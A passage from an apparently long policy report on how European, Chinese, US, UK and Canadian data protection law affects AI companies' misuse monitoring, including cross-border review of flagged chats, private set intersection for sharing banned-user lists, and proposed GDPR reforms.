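The surveys' complaint that companies hid more than the law required has better support. The GDPR does not protect the contact details of companies as such, or those of most people outside Europe who buy a domain from a non-European seller. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (2021), a peer-reviewed study of more than a billion records, found that over 85 per cent of large providers redacted European records at scale, and that over 60 per cent did the same for records from elsewhere. Applying one rule to every record cost providers less than checking each owner.

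Access on request did not replace what investigators had lost. Sellers often ignored or refused requests, according to Weissinger and colleagues, and ICANN's plan for a central system allowed up to ten business days for an answer. About 65 per cent of the security experts surveyed said they needed an answer within a day for malware and phishing, because such attacks do most of their damage in the first hours or days. In November 2023 ICANN opened a pilot service that forwards requests to participating sellers, who still decide each one. NIS2 goes further on paper, requiring a reply within 72 hours and the publication of non-personal registration data.

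Nobody has shown convincingly that the redactions increased abuse. The security company Recorded Future found no increase in spam in the first three months. APWG's counts of phishing later rose several times over, but the pandemic moved much of daily life online in the same period, and no comparable set of domains kept its records public. Investigators may still have prevented less harm than before without this showing up in the totals. Before AI companies begin sharing warnings, they could avoid the same gap in the evidence by recording how often banned users reappear elsewhere.

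### Matching lists without showing them

In 2018 APWG proposed publishing hashes of domain owners' contact details instead of hiding them. Investigators could have linked 300 domains to the same person without learning who it was. But ordinary hashes have the same weakness here as in red-team records, since anyone can hash a suspected address and look for a match.

Private set intersection avoids this. It is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share. Suppose company W has a list of banned users and company R wants to know whether any of them are its customers. Both use the same function $H$, which turns an email address into a number in a suitable mathematical group. Each company also chooses a secret number, $w$ for W and $r$ for R.

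1. R computes $H(x)^r$ for each customer's address $x$ and sends the results to W.
2. W raises each result to the power $w$ and returns them in the same order.
3. W also sends $H(y)^w$ for each banned address $y$.
4. R raises those to the power $r$ and compares the two sets.

Since $(H(x)^r)^w = (H(x)^w)^r$, two results match only if the addresses are the same, apart from a negligible chance of coincidence. If W has banned 10,000 people and 300 of them use R, R learns about those 300 and cannot read the other 9,700 entries. W learns roughly how many customers R has but not who they are.

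This largely answers the objection that most recipients of a warning do not need it. R could also rely on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that the entries it cannot read are not personal data in its hands. The 300 matches are personal data, so both companies still need a lawful basis for processing them and, if the list records crimes, an authorisation under Article 10.

The method finds only exact matches, so a banned user with a new email address escapes detection. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing banned ones. Payment cards are harder to replace than email addresses, but matching a stolen card would lead to its innocent owner. A dishonest R could also add a journalist's or a rival's email address to its customer list to find out whether W had banned that person. W can make this harder by limiting the number of queries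 and auditing R's list. Finally, a match does not show that W was right to ban the person, so it should start a review of what they did on R's own service. Lantern requires such a review, and the Dutch banks' register uses a simpler version.

### Uncertain law for people, a free choice for techniques

The main obstacle in Europe to sharing warnings that identify people is legal uncertainty. No regulator has settled whether Article 10 covers an unproven accusation by an AI company, or how long a competitor may keep a warning about someone who is not yet its customer. Where Article 10 does apply, it expressly prohibits sharing the warning unless national law authorises it, and only legislation can remove that prohibition.

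Data protection law hardly restricts companies from sharing techniques, jailbreaks and most file hashes. Companies that share little of this material either worry about antitrust law, as many in the United States say they do, or have chosen not to help their competitors.

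## Rules that keep data inside a country or region

A company that shares conversations only with its own staff can still face legal limits if some of those staff work abroad. Chatbot services have users almost everywhere, and a small company saves a lot of money by having one team review flagged conversations from all of them. Some laws let data leave the country if the company meets certain conditions. Others require the company to store data inside the country, or forbid it from giving data to foreign authorities.

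### Conditional transfers and outright bans

Under Chapter V of the GDPR, a transfer of personal data abroad usually depends on an adequacy decision by the European Commission or on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises European-level protection. Since the Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, a sender that uses the clauses must also check whether the destination's laws allow the recipient to keep that promise, and stop sending data if those laws do not.

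Article 49 adds narrow exceptions, such as for legal claims and for important public interests recognised in EU or national law. As a last resort, a company may make a one-off transfer of data about a few people for compelling legitimate interests, but it must inform the regulator and the people concerned. That might cover a single report to a foreign police force about a planned shooting, but it would not cover a team abroad that opens hundreds of European users' conversations a day.

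China's rules are stricter. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that hold data on very large numbers of people, to store personal data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it. Article 41 of that law and Article 36 of the Data Security Law, also from 2021, forbid organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Neither article has an exception for emergencies. If a user in Vancouver told a Chinese company's chatbot about a plan to attack a school, and the company stored the conversation in Hangzhou, it would need the Chinese government's approval before sending the conversation to the Canadian police.

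Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred American companies from selling sensitive data about large numbers of Americans to buyers in China and a few other countries. Companies may give their staff in those countries access to such data only under strict security requirements. The rule might well apply to a safety team in Shanghai that could read thousands of Americans' conversations about their health.

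### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

The best-known chatbot companies are American, so safety work depends heavily on data transfers from the EU to the United States. Since 2023 the EU–US Data Privacy Framework has allowed these transfers to American companies that publicly commit to its rules. It was still in force on 19 November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Court of Justice annulled both of its predecessors because of American surveillance law and Europeans' lack of legal remedies.

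Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, has asked the same court to annul the current one. He lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his grounds. He disputes the independence and legal basis of the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. He also argues that intelligence agencies should need authorisation before they collect data in bulk, and objects to the US President's power to secretly update the purposes for which they may do so.

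A newer problem comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight. The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, whose cases ended the two earlier agreements, counts 259 references to the FTC in the EU's decision and calls for the decision to be withdrawn (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2026) likewise concludes that the removal power rules out independence by European standards. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Talus, as chair of the EDPB, asked the European Commission to review the framework in light of the ruling.

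Officials on both sides told a conference in November that they saw no threat to the framework. Schrems was preparing a new case but had not yet filed it.

The effect of any annulment on a safety team would depend on the court's reason. If the court objected only to the Federal Trade Commission's loss of independence, companies could probably switch to standard clauses, which other institutions enforce. If it accepted Latombe's arguments about bulk surveillance, the clauses would be in doubt too, because companies using them have to assess the same American surveillance law.

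### The TikTok decision

In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025), or DPC, announced fines of €530 million against TikTok, with €485 million for unlawfully transferring Europeans' data to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers properly. TikTok had told the DPC that it did not store the data in China, but staff of its parent group, ByteDance, could open it from there. The DPC treated this access as a transfer because the staff's computers in China processed the data.

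In its own legal assessment, TikTok accepted that Chinese law could not be considered equivalent to EU law, partly because of the National Intelligence Law. The company argued that tightly controlled remote access kept the data safe because Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data stored abroad. The DPC found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law and practice applied to data that staff processed in China. This finding did not depend on evidence that any Chinese official had seen the data.

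TikTok had also wrongly told the inquiry that it did not store European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that some had been stored there, and the DPC opened a second inquiry that July.

TikTok appealed. In June 2026, Ireland's High Court upheld both findings against the company, according to *The TikTok decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The court held that a regulator does not have to examine foreign law itself and can rely on gaps in the company's assessment. But it cancelled the order to suspend transfers and told the DPC to reconsider, because the DPC had refused to look at one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why the company's newer safeguards, including pseudonymisation, made no difference.

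The amount of the fine is also undecided. Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine* records that on 29 July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, points out that the June ruling left TikTok free to continue the transfers while the DPC reconsiders. The transfers had also continued during the appeal. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the High Court thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok from a suspension nearly impossible to quantify.

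### One safety team for every region

Suppose an American chatbot company's Irish subsidiary stores Europeans' conversations in Dublin, and its sister companies employ reviewers in San Francisco and Manila. At 2 a.m. in France, the software flags a conversation in which a woman in Lyon asked where her former husband parks. A reviewer in Manila, where the working day has started, opens it.

The text is still on a server in Dublin, but by the DPC's reasoning the company has transferred it to the Philippines, which has no adequacy decision. The Irish subsidiary therefore needs standard contractual clauses with the Philippine company and a sound assessment of Philippine law. Its privacy policy must name the Philippines and explain that staff there can open the data remotely. The American company's membership in the Data Privacy Framework is enough to cover the reviewer in San Francisco, as long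 as the framework remains valid. Chapter V has no exception for misuse monitoring, so the purpose of the review makes little difference.

Whether remote access counts as a transfer may depend on who employs the reviewer. In guidelines from 2023, the EDPB said that an employee who opens her own company's data from abroad does not cause a transfer, because she is part of the company and not a separate recipient. The staff in the TikTok case worked for other companies in the group. An Irish company could therefore avoid a transfer by employing reviewers in Manila directly, though it would still have to protect the data against access by a foreign state. The EDPB warned that in some countries the company might have to prohibit remote access.

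### Regional storage and regional reviewers

Microsoft avoids most of these questions for business customers who deploy its OpenAI models in the European Economic Area. The employees who may read these customers' flagged prompts are in that area, and a team manager must approve each request for access. Microsoft keeps the abuse-monitoring records in the region the customer chose, even if the customer lets the model process prompts elsewhere. Microsoft accepts that access by staff outside its wider "EU Data Boundary" is a transfer under European law, even though the data stay in its European data centres.

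In February 2025, OpenAI began offering European data storage to business customers. For API projects in Europe, it processed requests in the region and kept no prompts or responses. This avoided storing Europeans' text abroad, but it left nothing for a reviewer to read later. Under the GDPR, OpenAI could have kept flagged text in Europe and had people there review it, subject to the usual limits on retention.

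Keeping data in Europe does not fully protect it from foreign governments. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets American authorities require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, told French senators he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed over this way without French approval.

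Regional teams are also expensive for small companies. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.8 people working 35 hours each. Three separate regional teams would need at least 14.4 people, even if a single global team of five could handle every flag. A company with thousands of flags a day needs many reviewers anyway, so it would lose much less by dividing them into regional teams.

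### When a campaign crosses regions

Dividing the work also hides connections between accounts. Imagine a fraud ring with 12 accounts, four each in Europe, the United States and India. A global team could compare every account with every other, which makes

$$\frac{12 \times 11}{2} = 66$$

pairs. Each regional team can compare only its own four accounts, or six pairs, so together the teams see 18 pairs and miss the other 48. If the company opens an investigation only when it finds ten similar accounts, none of the three teams will open one.

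The teams can recover part of this without sending personal data. The European team might tell the others to look for new accounts that ask for the same fake bank letter in several languages, and each team could then search its own records. But one team has to notice the pattern first, and four accounts may look like unrelated customers. To confirm that the same people run all 12 accounts, the company would probably have to compare payment details or IP addresses across borders, and the transfer rules would apply again.

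### DeepSeek and access by the state

The campaign example supports letting reviewers see data from everywhere. But European regulators had reason to worry about data leaving the region when a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became popular in January 2025. Its privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

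In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. DeepSeek had not complied with her request to stop transferring German users' data to China, make the transfers lawful or withdraw the app in Germany. She said the company had not shown that the data received equivalent protection in China, where the authorities have extensive rights of access.

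Safety review could make state access more harmful, although neither regulator objected to the review itself. Reviewers read private conversations and pick out those that look dangerous, and a government may disagree with them about what is dangerous. If a Uyghur exile in Munich asked a chatbot for help publicising her brother's imprisonment, and the conversation was flagged and stored in China, the police could use it to find her family. Noyb and Latombe raise a related concern about American intelligence agencies, though the United States at least offers Europeans a formal way to complain.

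Storage in China creates a problem for European investigators as well. If a user in Hamburg planned an attack with DeepSeek's help, Article 36 would forbid DeepSeek from giving German police the stored conversation without Chinese approval. A European company can avoid both problems by downloading DeepSeek's publicly available model and running it on its own servers. DeepSeek would then see none of the conversations, so the company would have to do any misuse monitoring itself.

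### Exchange between national safety institutes

In November 2024, ten government institutes that test advanced AI models formed an international network, with members from countries including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Their joint tests have mostly used prompts that the testers wrote, which raise few questions under data transfer rules. Incident data are harder to exchange because the log of a real attack may include what users and victims wrote.

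An EU adequacy decision does not always cover the other country's government.

| Destination | Whom the EU's decision covers | Could the national institute receive identifiable logs under it? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Companies and public bodies | Yes |
| South Korea | Companies and public bodies, with a few exceptions | Probably |
| Japan | Businesses | Doubtful, because a public agency hosts the institute |
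| Canada | Organisations subject to PIPEDA | No, because the institute belongs to a federal department |
| United States | Companies that have joined the framework | No, because the institute belongs to the Department of Commerce |

The GDPR also lets public authorities exchange data under a binding agreement or, with a regulator's approval, a less formal administrative arrangement. European financial supervisors have had such an arrangement with their counterparts abroad since 2019, and AI institutes could copy it. The AI Act lets the Commission and national authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but the British and American institutes are not regulators, so this may not help them.

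In the meantime, the institutes can exchange descriptions of attack techniques, which need not contain personal data.

### Local review or treaties

Reviewing text locally and sending only the findings abroad works for most incidents. Fewer people see the text, and a finding that identifies nobody needs no legal basis for transfer. The main weakness is that headquarters has to trust the local team. If reviewers in Dublin wrongly clear a conversation, nobody in San Francisco can correct them. Local review is also dangerous in a country that persecutes its critics, because the police there can order the local staff to hand over the text.

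Treaties are more useful when someone abroad needs to know who the user is. A 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, would let authorities in one member country quickly obtain stored data from a provider in another when someone's life or safety is at significant and imminent risk. It includes its own data protection rules. But the authorities have to request the data first, so the protocol would not have helped before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. China has not joined the convention, and governments take years to negotiate and ratify such agreements.

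In an emergency involving a European conversation, the Dublin team could take a simpler route and report the threat to the Irish police, who could then alert police in the country concerned. A separate EU directive governs data transfers by police and allows them to send data abroad to protect someone's life or prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security. A company would have more trouble justifying the same transfer under Article 49 of the GDPR. The extra step takes time, so the company would need to arrange contacts with the local police in advance.

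### A ban in China, conditions in Europe

China expressly prohibits giving stored data to foreign courts and law enforcement without approval, and this rule has the most serious consequences when a life is at risk. The GDPR also prohibits transfers unless they meet one of its conditions, but a company can usually meet one for reviewers in the United States, or avoid the transfer by hiring reviewers in Europe. The obstacle under the GDPR is mostly legal uncertainty about how long the EU–US framework will last and how thoroughly a company must assess foreign law. If a provider offers regional processing only when no data is stored, that is its own choice rather than a legal requirement, since Microsoft keeps both the records and the reviewers in Europe.

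## Proposals to change the general law in the EU, the UK and Canada

Legislators could settle many of the uncertainties in data protection law. The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, the UK has amended its own version, and the Canadian government has introduced a bill to update PIPEDA. None of these reforms is aimed mainly at AI safety, so it is unclear whether they would help a company keep flagged chats, hold logs for an investigation, audit old training data or share abuse signals.

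### The Digital Omnibus on data

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and several other laws in one package. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, and would narrow the definition of personal data. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law and created Article 4a on bias testing.

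The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position, or mandate, on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They had changed their position on AI more than once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that their April draft opposed the Commission's AI article. A month later, Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reported that similar wording was back. At the end of June, eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

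Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate in the end, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The privacy group noyb nevertheless counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article, and says in *KI* (2026) that the German government also wanted to limit people's rights to information and correction against AI companies. Both accounts can be right, because Germany's main complaint was that the mandate protected trade secrets too weakly, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

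| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | New Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | New Article 88bis, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |
| Sensitive data left in AI data sets | New exception | Same exception, limited to incidental leftovers |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower for organisations that cannot identify the person | Unchanged, with a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
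| Scientific research | Broad definition | Definition based on principles |
| Incident reports | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point in each country |

The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and talks with the Council and the Commission can start only after that. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions (summarised in MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026)). The full Parliament may adopt a position closer to the Council's. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) grades more than 1,000 amendments and gives its worst marks to the European People's Party, the largest political group. The grades come from a campaigning organisation, but they suggest that the AI article has plenty of support.

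### Legitimate interests for AI

Article 88bis would state that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI systems and models on the basis of legitimate interests. People disagree about whether the balancing test would still apply. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that such processing would "automatically be lawful", even for decades-old data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply under the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns more cautiously of a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. Cornelißen thinks the test remains, because the article refers to the GDPR's provision on legitimate interests, which contains the test. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), a legal analysis, took the same view of the Commission's version.

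Cornelißen's reading is the more natural one. But noyb could still be partly right in practice, because a regulator would find it harder to rule against a use that legislators had specifically approved.

For safety work, the article would mostly confirm what companies already do. The EDPB accepted in 2024 that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the new article on condition that legislators added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). Checking the chat of the woman in Lyon, which the software flagged as possible stalking, is probably part of operating the chatbot, so the article would cover it. But nobody seriously doubted that the company had a legitimate interest in stopping stalkers. The company would still have to show that it needed her chat for a second year and that her rights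 did not outweigh that need.

The article would be more useful to a company that wants to train a misuse filter on flagged chats, because that is plainly AI development. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, reproduces the Commission's preamble, under which companies should consider whether a use benefits society, for example by detecting bias or producing "accurate and safe outputs". A filter for weapons requests would do well on this criterion. A plan to train the next chatbot on everyone's conversations to make it more accurate might also do well, though it involves far more people. The article would not help a company that wants to warn a competitor or the police about a user, because on an ordinary reading such a warning is neither development nor operation of an AI system.

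The Commission's version could have harmed misuse monitoring. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists an unconditional right to object among that version's safeguards. If monitoring counted as operating an AI system, a stalker could have objected to it, and the company would have had to stop checking his chats. The Council chose the ordinary right to object, which lets the company refuse if it has compelling grounds.

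### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

On a strict reading of Article 9, training on large amounts of web text may be permanently unlawful, because no filter removes every mention of someone's illness or religion. A filter that caught 98 per cent of such passages would miss 20,000 in every million. OpenAI's masking tool caught roughly that share of personal information on a benchmark.

The proposed exception covers this leftover data if the company has tried to avoid it. The company must erase any it finds. If erasure is impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, it must instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. According to ztfr.eu, the Council added requirements to check regularly that the safeguards work and to record the results throughout the system's life.

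This would help an auditor looking for planted documents or laboratory manuals, who does not need the sensitive data. But the duty to erase makes it harder to keep an archive for audits. Suppose the auditor's software identifies 5,000 pages about people's illnesses, and one of them turns out to explain why the model gives dangerous medical advice. The company would have to delete that page with the rest and could keep only a note of its address and date. If the company may keep the data because it cannot erase them, the ban on disclosure to third parties could still exclude an independent auditor. Article 4a has the same problem.

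The exception would help even less with flagged chats. Under the Council's May draft, it should not cover sensitive data "collected through prompts". If the final law keeps this limit, the company in the Lyon example could not use the exception for the information about the woman's antidepressants. If the limit is dropped, the company would normally have to erase that information once a reviewer had read it, because the reviewer would have identified sensitive data. Either way, the legal basis for keeping such chats would stay as uncertain as it is now.

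### Pseudonymised data and research

The Commission wanted the GDPR to say that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person it relates to. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition should say what personal data is "instead of what it is not". They also did not want the Commission to decide which pseudonymised data fall outside the law. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the head of the EDPS as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

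The Council kept the definition but included part of the idea in Article 25a, which resembles the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify anyone. If that party passed the data to someone who could identify people, the GDPR would apply again. The GDPR would always apply to processors. The EDPB, rather than the Commission, would explain which techniques are good enough.

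Article 25a could help an independent evaluator who receives coded transcripts, provided the text itself identifies nobody, but not one working on the company's instructions, because that evaluator would be a processor. It would help no more than the judgment does with abuse warnings that a competitor can act on.

The new definition of research may matter more to evaluators. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes the Council's version as based on principles, with targeted exemptions from some duties. The May draft's principles included sound methods, ethical standards, independence and results that others can verify. Researchers could also pursue commercial aims and withhold trade secrets when they publish. A company could not qualify just by calling its work research.

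METR would fit this fairly well even if a company redacted parts of its reports, but a product team adjusting its own misuse filter would fit much less well. The draft also lets researchers who reuse data publish a general notice instead of informing people individually, if individual notices would take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company could rarely rely on that, because it has its users' email addresses.

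### One place to report incidents

After a cyberattack, a company may have to report it separately to several authorities. The Commission proposed a single entry point for these reports for the whole EU. The Council prefers one in each country, with an EU website explaining who must report what. Under the May draft, governments would have 30 months to set up the national entry points, so if an agreement took effect at the end of 2027, they would have until mid-2030.

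The May draft lists reports under the GDPR, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and three other laws, but not the AI Act. If an AI system deleted patients' records, the hospital could report the data breach and the security incident together, but the system's provider would report separately under the AI Act.

The mandate would also narrow the duty to report breaches to the data protection regulator. Companies would have to report only those likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. Regulators would receive far fewer trivial reports, but they would also hear less about small failures that may come before a large one, such as an assistant that occasionally shows one customer another customer's address. Companies would still have to document every breach, so an investigator who knew to ask could find the record.

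### Who benefits from simpler rules

Ireland, which chaired the Council's negotiations, says the package will cut compliance costs and help innovation. Some supporters of reform think the Council has done too little. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that member states had moved binding reforms into the preamble and EDPB guidance, and that this would give more influence to the regulators whose caution was part of the problem. The Council has since restored an article on AI but left much of the detail to the EDPB.

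Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, opposes the Commission's text. He cites the Commission's own estimate that all its simplification packages combined would save less than €12 billion a year, about 0.07 per cent of the EU's economic output. He expects large American companies to gain most, since they already hold the data and can afford lawyers to interpret vague new clauses. He also sees a security risk, because a narrower definition of personal data would remove protection from advertising data that hostile services have used to track soldiers and politicians. The Council has decided to keep the current definition, which partly answers this objection.

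Simpler rules help safety teams only if lawyers can apply them with confidence. A small company that deletes flagged chats early for fear of a fine would benefit from a plain statement that it may keep them, but Article 88bis does not contain one.

### Recognised legitimate interests in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a seventh lawful basis, called recognised legitimate interests, which has applied since February 2026. An organisation that needs personal data for a purpose on the act's list does not have to weigh that purpose against the person's rights. The list covers:

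- national security, public security and defence;
- responding to civil emergencies;
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime, and catching or prosecuting offenders;
- safeguarding children, and adults at risk who cannot protect themselves;
- giving data to a body that has asked for them to carry out its public task.

If the stalking example took place in Leeds instead of Lyon, the company would have to show that it needed the chat to prevent or detect a crime, which stalking is in the UK, but not that this need outweighed the woman's interests. For the information about her antidepressants, it could rely on the condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. The 2025 act also treats reuse for crime prevention or safeguarding as compatible with the original purpose in most cases. A company that had stored chats only to show users their history could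 therefore search them for stalkers without assessing the GDPR's compatibility factors.

The British reform is the most useful of the three for sharing abuse signals. A company could send a suspected groomer's email address to a competitor without either company doing a balancing test, although the sender would still need a condition in the 2018 act for data about alleged crimes. The reform does much less for other safety work. If an AI agent wipes a company's records by accident, there may be no crime, and the investigator would then have to rely on ordinary legitimate interests. So would an auditor investigating why a model leaks addresses, but not one searching training data for child abuse images.

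The main objection concerns people the software flags by mistake, who made up about 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged users in the earlier example. The balancing test makes a company consider how keeping their chats may harm them. Without it, they rely on the other rules, which still require the company to need the data, delete them on time and answer objections. The necessity requirement gives some of the same protection, because British regulators ask whether a use is targeted and proportionate. But a company that shares every flag with five competitors could convince itself that sharing each one helps to prevent crime. Ministers can also add purposes to the list with Parliament's approval, so a future government could extend the list to weaker cases.

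EU countries could not simply copy the list. In its 2016 judgment in the Breyer case on IP addresses, the Court of Justice held that a member state may not decide the balancing test in advance for whole categories of data without allowing for individual circumstances. To adopt a similar list, the EU would have to amend the GDPR and respect its Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the European Commission seems to find the British approach acceptable. In December 2025, six months after the act became law, it renewed its decision that the UK protects personal data adequately.

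### Deletion under Canada's privacy bill

CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026) reports that the Canadian bill of 15 June would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data. It would also let Canadians ask companies to delete their personal information. The bill is the Liberal government's third attempt to update the law.

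How this would affect safety records depends on how the exceptions are worded. The previous attempt, Bill C-27 of 2022, lapsed in January 2025. It would have let a company refuse to delete data that it needed for a legal defence or other legal remedies, or that another law or the reasonable terms of a contract required it to keep. The company could also have refused if its retention policy already set a date for deletion and it told the person how long was left.

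With exceptions like these, a chatbot company could publish a two-year retention period for flagged chats and refuse a banned user's request to delete them sooner. This is convenient for safety teams, but it also lets the company decide much of the exception's scope. The exception for retention policies did not apply to minors. If a 15-year-old had described a plan to attack his school and then asked the company to delete the chat, it would have needed another reason to keep it, perhaps its contract terms. Children's privacy is a good reason for stricter rules, but investigators may need those records after a suicide or a shooting.

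C-27 also had a provision that came closer to a safety clause than anything in the EU's package. It would have let a company collect and use personal information without consent where necessary for the safety of a product or service it provided, if a reasonable person would expect this and the aim was not to influence the individual's behaviour. Misuse monitoring could have fitted this provision well. The provision did not cover disclosure, so it would not have helped a company warn competitors.

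One regulator would enforce both the 2026 bill and the digital safety rules in Bill C-34. If a company said that privacy law prevented it from making a report to the police, the regulator could check that claim against the privacy rules it enforces. But the regulator might favour one of its two jobs over the other, especially after a shooting.

### A general AI clause or a narrow safety clause

| Task | EU: Council's position | UK: 2025 act | Canada: deletion rules like those in C-27 |
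|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping flagged chats | Confirms a lawful basis already in use; leaves the problem of sensitive data | No balancing test for crime prevention or safeguarding | Company may refuse deletion until its published period ends, with less room for minors |
| Holding logs for an investigation | No new exception to the right to erasure | Helps if someone may have committed a crime | Company may keep logs it needs for legal claims |
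| Auditing old training data | Tolerates leftover sensitive data but requires erasure once found | Helps mainly with illegal material | Little effect |
| Sharing abuse signals | Helps only if the recipient cannot identify anyone | Helps with suspected crimes | No effect |

The EU's proposed AI clause mostly does not address the problems safety teams face. It would remove doubt about whether developing AI is a legitimate interest, which matters to a company whose commercial plans regulators might question. Safety teams have difficulty when a flagged chat mentions an illness, when they need to store data for a second year, or when a warning to a competitor accuses someone of a crime. A general clause would still allow some useful work that a list of approved purposes would exclude, because researchers cannot always say in advance what harm they are looking for.

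A narrow clause modelled on Article 4a could deal with those problems directly by naming the harms, fixing a retention period and requiring prompt review of flags. It could also state when a company may warn competitors. Unlike the British list, it could keep the balancing test, so that companies would still have to weigh the interests of people flagged by mistake.

Keeping the meaning of "safety" narrow is difficult. The Commission's phrase about accurate and safe outputs already combines product quality with protection from harm, and "AI safety research" in Anthropic's terms is about as broad. A narrow clause would need to forbid using the data to improve products in general. Legislators would also have to state that a harm missing from the list could still justify monitoring under ordinary legitimate interests, or companies might stop looking for it.

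ztfr.eu asks why AI should get special treatment for sensitive data that comparable uses do not. A safety clause could avoid this by covering any online service, since a stalker may use a dating app or a map as easily as a chatbot. That would make it more consistent but also widen it considerably, and email and private messages would need to stay out because the ePrivacy Directive protects them separately.

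On balance, a narrow clause would do more than Article 88bis for flagged chats and abuse signals. Audits of training data need a smaller change to the exception for leftover sensitive data. Legislators could let a company keep any such data it finds under restricted access for a fixed period instead of erasing it at once, and give access to outside auditors bound to secrecy. The Parliament could still include either change in the position it plans to adopt in February.
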